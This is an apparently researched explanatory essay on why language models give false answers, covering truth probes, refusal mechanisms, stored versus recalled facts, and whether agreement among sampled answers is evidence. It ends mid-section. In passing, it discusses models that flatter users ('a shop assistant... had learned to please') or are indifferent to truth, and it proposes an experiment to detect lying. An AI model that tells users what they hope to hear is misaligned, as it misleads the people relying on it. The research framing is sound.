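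The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only property that behaves like this. If most websites would endorse a statement, most would reject its negation, so a probe might find what people commonly say instead of what is true. If fifty websites have misprinted a date, for example, the probe might classify the wrong date as true. They also found that probes of this kind could fail on simple negations of the sentences they were trained on. They considered the existing probes inadequate but left open whether models have beliefs, because an internal record of what is true could help a model predict text.

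Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) extended this criticism in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Most probes place true and false at opposite ends of one line, so a statement about which the model has no information must fall between them or, worse, at one end. Most also read only the last token of a sentence and treat the correct label as the model's own opinion.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that reads every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. They tested it on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Older probes often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence. The new probe mostly classified them as neither, and it also worked better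 than older probes on subjects it hadn't been trained on.

The signals for true and false were almost fully separate, scoring 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 if they were opposites on a single line and 2 if they were fully separate. To check that the models used the signal for truth, the researchers pushed the activations along it partway through a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in". This changed the probability of the correct next word more than that of a random word. The effect was nearly three times as large as with one common older probe. Another older probe did almost as well on this test but transferred poorly, so a signal can influence a model's answers without being a general signal for truth.

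These findings matter for the Bullshit Index, which represents a model's belief as a single number between 0 and 1. If models have a separate signal for statements they know nothing about, that number can't represent it, because 0.5 might mean either balanced evidence or none. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that models answering multiple-choice questions about truth tended to overuse one option. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. *Machine Bullshit* measured belief with similar questions.

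A simpler possible explanation for the third signal is that the probe detects strange names rather than missing knowledge, since "Staakess" doesn't look like anything in the training text. A fairer test would use real towns that the model has read about without learning where they are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

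The difference between recognising a name and knowing something about it is central to an account that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides whether to answer a question about a person. They looked for "features", patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for the influence of one feature on another. In outline, the mechanism works like this:

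1. A question to the assistant activates features for being unable to answer. Left alone, these lead to a refusal, so declining is the default.
2. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for familiar people and things.
3. Those features suppress the ones behind the refusal, and the model answers.
4. An unfamiliar name, such as the invented Michael Batkin, doesn't activate them, so the model says that it doesn't know.

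The researchers tested this by artificially activating the features for a known answer. The model then stopped declining to answer and quite consistently said that Michael Batkin plays chess.

Something similar can happen without any intervention. If a name is just familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has learned little else about the person, it has to answer with almost no information. This would explain why a model might decline a question about a nonsense name but invent a publication for a real but minor scientist. It could also invent details about a bridge whose name resembles hundreds of others.

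On this account, the false answer comes from an error about what the model knows, not about the bridge. That doesn't fit a system with no concern for truth, because the model has a mechanism that can stop it from answering when it lacks knowledge. Nor does it fit a model that reports a false belief. However, the evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one model, and the tracing method captures only part of what the network computes.

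### Facts that models store but don't produce

The phrase "knows but doesn't say" fits other cases better. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three open models express with what a probe can read from their internal states. They sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it.

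They defined knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. Suppose the candidate answers for the bridge are 1911 and four wrong years. If a scoring method ranks 1911 above three of the four, the model's knowledge by that method is 0.75. The external scores came from the model's token probabilities, including Kadavath's method of asking the model whether an answer is true. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions.

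The internal score was higher for all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model these questions again and comparing its answers would be unlikely to find the right one.

This shows that models contain usable information that doesn't reach their answers, but not that they withhold it. Picking the right year from a list is easier than coming up with it, for people as well as models, and we don't consider a quiz contestant indifferent to truth for recognising an answer only after hearing it.

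Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much larger models, without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. Then they asked four ordinary questions about each fact, two in the article's direction and two reversed. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

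GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The definitions don't explain the pattern of failures, though. The best models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the two often differed by more than 25 percentage points. They also did worse at answering reversed questions, but no worse at recognising the right answers in a list.

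Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It can therefore help with facts that can't be worked out by calculation, provided the model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Such failures look more like honest error than indifference to the truth, since reasoning often produces the right answer. However, all the facts came from Wikipedia, so the results provide little evidence about obscure facts, such as those about a bridge mentioned in one line of a county newsletter.

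### An experiment that could settle it

These studies show models failing to report the truth for at least three reasons. The shop assistant had the facts in its prompt but had learned to please. Claude 3.5 Haiku could treat a familiar name as a sign of knowledge. GPT-5 had stored facts that it couldn't retrieve. To tell which reason explains a given false answer, an experimenter would need to know what the model had learned, what its internal states represented and whether those states affected what it said. No study described here established all three.

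A better experiment could use invented bridges:

1. Train an open model further on documents about the bridges, so that the experimenters know exactly what it has read. Some bridges would have one well-attested opening year. For others, a source that is accurate about everything else would give one year and fifty copies of a misprint another. Some names would appear often but never with a date, and some wouldn't appear at all.
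2. Train a probe for true, false and neither on unrelated subjects. Check that it works on new ones, and fix it before looking at any answers about bridges.
3. Make two copies of the model and give both RLHF on a separate set of bridges. The raters of one copy would see the records, and the raters of the other wouldn't.
4. Ask both copies about the remaining bridges, sometimes neutrally and sometimes on behalf of a user who plainly hopes that the bridge is Victorian.
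5. Alter the signal that the probe has found, and see whether the answers change.

If false answers are honest errors, they should match the internal signal whatever the user hopes for, and change when the signal is altered. If the model is indifferent, it should tell hopeful users that their bridge is Victorian whether the signal indicates true, false or neither. If it lies, its false answers should depend on the signal but contradict it. The misprinted dates would show whether the probe had found truth or only popularity, and the names without dates would show whether familiarity alone can trigger an answer. Comparing the two copies would show how much of any indifference came from raters who couldn't check the answers.

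The last step needs a control. If altering the signal has no effect on the answers, the model may be indifferent to truth, or the probe may have found something the model never uses. The neutral questions can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose altering the signal changes the year the model gives when a user simply asks for it, but not when the user hopes the bridge is Victorian. Then the model has a working representation of the answer but stops using it when the user hopes for a particular one.

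## When agreement counts as evidence

Most users can't look inside a model for a signal of truth, but they can ask it the same question again. Voting and semantic entropy both rely on this. Long before language models, philosophers and mathematicians asked when agreement between sources makes a claim more credible. Their answer depends on how reliable each source is and how likely the sources would be to agree if the claim were false.

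### Coherence as truth and coherence as evidence

Some philosophers have held that truth is a kind of agreement. On the coherence theory of truth, a statement is true if and only if it fits with a certain set of other statements, usually ones that people believe. On the rival correspondence theory, "the bridge opened in 1911" is true because of what happened at the bridge that year.

*The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Brand Blanshard's 1939 argument for the theory. Blanshard held that we can test whether a belief is true by how well it fits with our other beliefs. If truth were correspondence to facts, he argued, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still be false, so coherence would not be a test of truth. He concluded that truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test never fails.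 A petrol gauge can be a good test of how full a tank is, even though it sometimes sticks and its reading is not the same thing as the petrol level.

Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth in 1907 on the grounds that false statements also cohere with some set of statements. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" is an example. Defenders of the theory answer that the set has to be one people believe, and nobody believes a set that fits this statement. But if everyone came to believe a guidebook's misprint about a bridge, and it conflicted with nothing else they believed, this version of the theory would make the misprint true.

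Sampling methods don't depend on the coherence theory of truth. They assume that the bridge opened in a particular year, whatever anyone writes about it, and they use agreement among sampled answers as fallible evidence of which year it was.

### Condorcet's jury

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, state it for a jury that must decide whether a defendant is guilty. It makes two assumptions:

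1. Competence: each juror has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is more than 1/2.
2. Independence: given the truth about the defendant, one juror's vote tells us nothing about another's.

The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

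So a majority of five mediocre judges is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five is right 16% of the time, and a larger panel does worse.

### What matching reports are worth

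The 84% figure is the probability that the majority is right, calculated before anyone has seen the votes. If all five judges agree, the probability is higher, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all say it is true. Each judgment multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, so the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

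Now suppose that four of the sources copied the first. They would have matched it whether it was right or wrong, so their reports add no evidence, and the probability is 70%.

In practice, people rarely know whether their sources copied one another. The last column of the table shows what happens if there is a 10% chance that all the later sources copied the first and a 90% chance that they are independent.

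| Agreeing reports | All independent | All copies of the first | 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70% | 76% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 70% | 70% |

Even a small suspicion of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence, and beyond a certain point more agreement makes the claim less credible. Independent sources that are each wrong 30% of the time should sometimes disagree. Five of them would be unanimous only about 17% of the time, whereas copies always agree, so seeing five agree raises the probability of copying from 10% to 39%. After twenty matching reports, copying is nearly certain, and the nineteen reports after the first add almost no evidence.

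### Witnesses who are barely credible

Agreement on a date is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because two sources that are both wrong about a date would probably name different years, while two that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question have to agree. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis built a theory of knowledge partly on this point in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each witness alone may deserve little trust, but there are so many false stories they could tell that several witnesses are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

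Suppose Aldermoor Mill Bridge could have opened in any of 100 years, all equally likely. Each witness has a 10% chance of naming the right year and otherwise picks one of the 99 wrong years at random. If one witness says 1911, the probability that the bridge opened that year is 10%. It rises to 55% if two independent witnesses say 1911, and to 93% if three do.

Lewis insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses will leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if none of them was credible beforehand. He was defending the view that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system of beliefs, with no need for a foundation of beliefs that are credible on their own.

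In the standard framework of probability, Lewis was right. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. If a single report that A is true leaves the probability of A unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether A is true or false. If the witnesses are also independent given the truth, the chance that they all make the report is the same in both cases, so their agreement isn't evidence for or against A. In the example, a witness who picks one of the 100 years at random is right 1% of the time, and the probability of 1911 stays at 1% however many such witnesses name it.

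BonJour's defenders have responded to this in several ways. William Roche reads BonJour as meaning only that a report by itself leaves the claim no more likely to be true than false. But a witness whose report raised the probability of 1911 from 1% to 50% would already be very informative. Huemer later decided that his argument had used the wrong definition of independence, and showed that under different definitions agreement can create credibility, though not that it must. Ted Poston thinks the result depends on the probabilistic framework and need not apply to theories that define coherence by how well beliefs explain one another. BonJour himself gradually moved away from the position.

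### Two impossibility results

Two results show that the example of Lewis's witnesses can't be extended to a general rule that more coherent sets of reports are more likely to be true. No measure of coherence makes this rule hold, even when the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable in each case.

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three claims. Each claim comes from a different source, and r measures how reliable the sources are. At r = 0.9, a source is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, and at r = 0.5 it is twice as likely. The middle columns give the probabilities before any reports, and the last two give the probability that all three claims are true after the sources report them.

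| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, r = 0.9 | All true, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Set B is more probable if the sources are good (r = 0.9), and set A is more probable if they are poor (r = 0.5). Coherence is supposed to depend on what the reports say and not on who makes them, so a measure has to rank the sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks as more coherent will be the less probable one in one of the cases, and the rule fails there.

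Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, found the same trouble in a simpler case, where two independent sources make exactly the same claim. Each source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or merely guessing. If the claim had probability h beforehand, its probability after both reports is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

| Probability beforehand | After two matching reports, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
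|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 33% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

A 50% claim starts out more probable than a 1% claim, but the 1% claim gains more from agreement because two guessers would rarely both hit on it. A 10% claim has little of either advantage when the sources are probably guessing, but does well when they are fairly likely to be reliable. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure treats agreement on an unlikely claim as more coherent, and scores the 10% claim at 10 and the 50% claim at 2. The 10% claim is also more probable than the 50% claim at r = 0.5, but much less probable at r = 0.1. Olsson proved that any measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement will, for some value of r, score a less probable claim higher. A measure that gives them all the same score avoids this problem only because it doesn't rank the claims in the table at all.

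Bovens and Hartmann think the best way out is to accept that we can't always say which of two sets is more coherent. Olsson replies that this isn't necessary, since a measure could treat the awkward pairs as equally coherent. Other critics want to hold more things fixed when comparing sets, but Olsson warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this could make the rule true by definition. The reply that matters most in practice comes from Staffan Angere's computer simulations. With almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, so the rule may still be useful as a heuristic.

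Agreement can still be evidence despite these two results. In Olsson's model, agreement between two sources that are probably guessing can raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 60%. But the amount of agreement alone isn't enough to work out how much to trust an answer. If a language model is asked two questions ten times each and never changes its answer to either, one answer may still deserve much more trust than the other.

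### Jurors who see the same evidence

The calculations that show agreement is strong evidence all assume that the sources are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List argue that this assumption is wrong for a real jury, because the jurors all see the same evidence. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Adding jurors would not correct for this, because the new jurors would be given the same misleading evidence.

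In Dietrich and List's model, the facts of the case produce one body of evidence, and each juror interprets it. The jurors' interpretations are independent only given that evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would, but the ideal reading can be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

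Suppose the evidence is misleading 10% of the time, and each juror has a 70% chance of reading it in the ideal way. One juror is right 66% of the time, and a majority of five is right 77% of the time. A jury of a million is right 90% of the time, and no jury can do better. In the published version, Dietrich and List (2004) say that Condorcet's assumption holds only if the state of the world itself is the latest common cause of all the votes.

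The slides for *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* distinguish shared causes of votes that are related to the facts from those that aren't, and propose treating voters as independent only after accounting for both kinds. This makes independence easier to defend but competence harder to defend, because jurors who have all seen a misleading clue are likely to vote the wrong way. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the two assumptions. They still accept that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge ones are infallible.

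### Why samples from one model are a special case

Repeated samples from a model are like a jury whose members all saw the same evidence. The software draws each sample separately, so in one sense the samples are independent. But suppose we know that Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in 1911, and the model's first answer is 1932. We should now expect 1932 to come up again, because the first answer is evidence about the model. The samples' latest common cause is the model and its prompt rather than the bridge, so they don't meet the requirement of Condorcet's jury theorem that they be independent given the truth.

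More samples therefore give a better estimate of the model's own probabilities, and the vote settles on whichever answer is most probable. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a limit on how long this can take. If the model has m possible answers, and the most probable one leads the next by a margin γ, then a vote over K samples returns the most probable answer with a probability of at least

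1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

Suppose a model gives 1932 with probability 70%, 1928 with 20% and the right year, 1911, with 10%. The margin between the top two answers is 0.5, so a vote over 40 samples will return 1932 with a probability of more than 98%. The chance that 1911 appears at least once among those samples is also more than 98%, so the vote will almost certainly reject a right answer that the model produced.

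Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this gap in published records of repeated sampling. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples, after which it hardly changed, although the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems. For a larger Llama model, tested on easier problems with up to 10,000 samples each, voting accuracy levelled off at 87%, although the right answer appeared at least once for essentially every problem.

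Voting still helped the small model a lot. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong, but with varied wrong answers. The samples behaved almost exactly like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Voting stopped improving because the most common answer to each of the remaining problems was wrong.

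*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that making samples more varied improves a vote over them only if it makes the right answer more common than any other. More variety always helps when a verifier can pick out the right answer, because that answer then needs to appear only once.

In the extreme case, a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and always repeats the same errors on the other 30. It scores 70% whether it answers each question once or takes a majority vote over a thousand samples. A second model has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers any of 100 yes-or-no questions. It also scores about 70% with one sample, but a majority vote over five raises this to 84%. Repeated sampling doesn't improve the first model's accuracy, even though its consistency makes it look more dependable.

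Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how much more likely the samples are to agree when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The agreement filter that Pandey and colleagues built for Apple's on-device model let through about 55% of the right answers and 8.5% of the wrong ones, so passing it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 6.4. That is useful evidence, but only for questions like the ones in the audit. For the model that always repeats its errors, agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

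### Several copies of the same newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic example of useless agreement in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he discusses someone who tries to confirm a memory by consulting an imaginary timetable. He writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*), and an imagined timetable that can't itself be tested can't confirm anything. He compares this to buying several copies of a newspaper to make sure that its reports are true.

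The newspaper comparison fits the model that always repeats its errors. It fits sampling in general slightly less well, because copies of a newspaper are identical and samples often aren't. Even so, a second copy can be useful if the first has a smudge over the date, since it shows what the paper printed, though not whether the paper was right. Similarly, further samples can expose an answer that came from an unlucky draw, or show by disagreeing that the model has no settled answer, but they can't reveal that a settled answer is false.

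### What an agreement check needs

Agreement about the date the bridge opened is evidence only if each source has some connection with the opening, though the connection can be weak, as it was for Lewis's witnesses. If a model was never trained on the county newsletter, or retained nothing from it, even a hundred matching answers from that model are not evidence of the date.

The sources must also be likely to disagree if they are wrong. We can judge this by tracing each one back to see what they have in common. A local newspaper from the week of the opening and the minutes of the council that paid for the bridge may share nothing except the event itself. Fifty websites that copied the same guidebook count as one source. Ten samples from one language model also share an origin, the model itself. If the question is reworded for each sample, they no longer share a prompt, but they still share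 the model's training.

Agreement on a precise answer is better evidence than agreement on a vague one. Two sources that both give "1911" are less likely to have matched by chance than two that both give "yes" or "early in the century".

Whoever runs the check has to count every answer, including those that disagree. If twenty people toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question, at least ten will always give the same answer, and someone who reported only those ten could make the result look impressive.

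Finally, someone has to measure how often the sources agree on wrong answers, using similar questions whose answers are known. A rate measured on questions about capital cities is a poor guide to the rate on questions about minor bridges. The same measurement would show how much a user gains by asking a second company's model. The two models don't share a network, but they may have learned from many of the same web pages, and their agreement is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

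## Experiments on wrong answers that agree

Since 2025, several teams have measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, both across repeated samples from one model and across different models.

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They then used mutual entailment, as semantic entropy does, to check whether all 16 meant the same. They tested nine models on general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. The table shows the errors six of the models made on TriviaQA.

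| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The largest models made far fewer errors, but asking again would have missed nearly a third of those errors. In both families, the number of self-consistent errors peaked at 7 or 8 billion parameters and then fell by at least a fifth. Tan and colleagues' claim that this number stays stable or rises as models grow is therefore true between the smallest and largest models, but not at every step. We also can't tell from the table how likely a unanimous answer is to be wrong, because larger models also give more unanimous answers that are right.

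The count also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the opening year of Aldermoor Mill Bridge as 1932 with probability 70%, 1928 with 20% and the correct year, 1911, with 10%. All 15 samples would then be 1932 only about once in 200 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 1932 rises to 91%, and all 15 would be 1932 in nearly one attempt in four.

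Some of these errors match popular misconceptions. One model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, as many blogs do, but the lightest is magnesium.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
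|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected wrong answers that showed no disagreement. Some of the right answers did show disagreement, so they looked more suspect. The other methods in the table don't count agreement and still did much worse, so their results are more informative. Even a probe, which reads the model's internal states, had more trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one that the model always gives.

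### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied partial agreement. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models questions, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

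Ding measured the rank correlation between the size of the majority and whether the majority was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table shows the practical effect on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those | Majority wrong on all questions |
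|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most often, but its high agreement was the weakest sign that an answer was correct. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate from 52% to 48%. Agreement was more useful for saving money. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

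Some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and drew 50 new samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with so few questions the margins of error overlap. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whichever answer was there.

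Lucky guesses also weaken the link between agreement and accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi estimates that Google's Gemma-3-12B, which got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond right, would have got only about 18% right without guessing, so more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Because nothing in a model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, even a perfect signal would have had an AUROC of only 0.735 for that model by this calculation, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.605.

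The GPT-4.1 results have other weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. But when Ding repeated part of the study with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini and was no more accurate. A few of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make agreement on the correct answer look like a shared error. For one question, the key is B, but every model Ding tested answered D.

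### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many newer models reason before answering, but the GPT-4.1 models, which date from 2025, mostly did not. Althoubi measured the effect of reasoning by testing two Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns it on or off. The setting doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so size or training can't explain differences between the two modes. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

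Althoubi's measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is how many of them give the answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose two of eight samples about the bridge give the right year, 1911. If four of the six wrong samples give 1932 and the other two each give a different year, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and a vote returns 1932. If the six wrong years are all different, the index is 0 and the vote returns 1911, even though the model was wrong just as often.

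The table shows the average index with reasoning off and on. The first three tests are competition mathematics, and the last two are multiple choice.

| Test | 8 billion parameters, off → on | 32 billion parameters, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
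| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand, but they aren't fully independent because they involve only two models. The index might also rise because reasoning solves the easier problems, so the remaining errors come from harder ones. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and the index rose in all nine.

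If wrong answers match more often, voting should help less. But relative to how much they could improve, reasoning models gained at least as much from voting as non-reasoning models. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 for four non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so they had less room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%. On the other four tests, reasoning models achieved a larger share, 16% against 9%.

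Voting still worked because reasoning also makes wrong answers rarer. In the Qwen3 comparisons, fewer than half of the answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. Whether the wrong answers agree matters mainly on these problems, because voting almost never fails on the others.

For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, agreement was slightly less useful for spotting wrong answers with reasoning on (AUROC 0.92) than with it off (0.95). Both scores are far better than Gemma's on GPQA Diamond, so agreement can be a good signal on mathematics problems with open answers and a poor one on hard multiple-choice questions. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes with stronger signs of confidence. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

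### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Asking another company's model should help if it makes different mistakes, but the evidence on whether it does seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues report that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Five other models repeated 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA and 13% to 29% on SciQ. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models share many errors. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the larger (13% expected by chance).

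The two studies calculate overlap from different totals. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues count every question on which the first model repeats an error, including those the second model gets right, and they require the second model to repeat the same error in all its samples. Suppose one model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. A second model gets 50 of them right and gives the first model's wrong answer on 25, but only 14 of those 25 have that answer in every sample. The overlap is 25 out of 50, or 50%, by Kim and colleagues' method and 14 out of 100, or 14%, by Tan and colleagues' method.

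How often wrong answers match by chance also depends on the question format. Two models choosing among three wrong options will often match by luck, but two that can write anything almost never will, so an overlap of 14% is high for open trivia questions. The studies all found that models share errors far more often than chance would produce, but by Tan's figures, a second model would still not repeat most of the first one's self-consistent errors.

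Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Ding saw something similar in a small test across companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. Their usual preferences among the answer letters would have produced about five matches. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, 6 of 12 wrong answers matched, which could be chance.

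Shared knowledge can't explain all of this agreement. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026) showed several models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Their Cohen's kappa was up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways.

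How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy as well as on how different it is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two for models that judge whether claims are true. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both then accept 16.6% of them. A second model from another family, with ρ at 0.26, would lower this to 14.5%. A second model that accepts only 15% of false claims would lower it to 10.4%, even with ρ still at 0.36.

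Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations in this example across 15 open models, using probes to classify claims as true or false from each model's internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Someone choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before its maker.

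### Votes across several models

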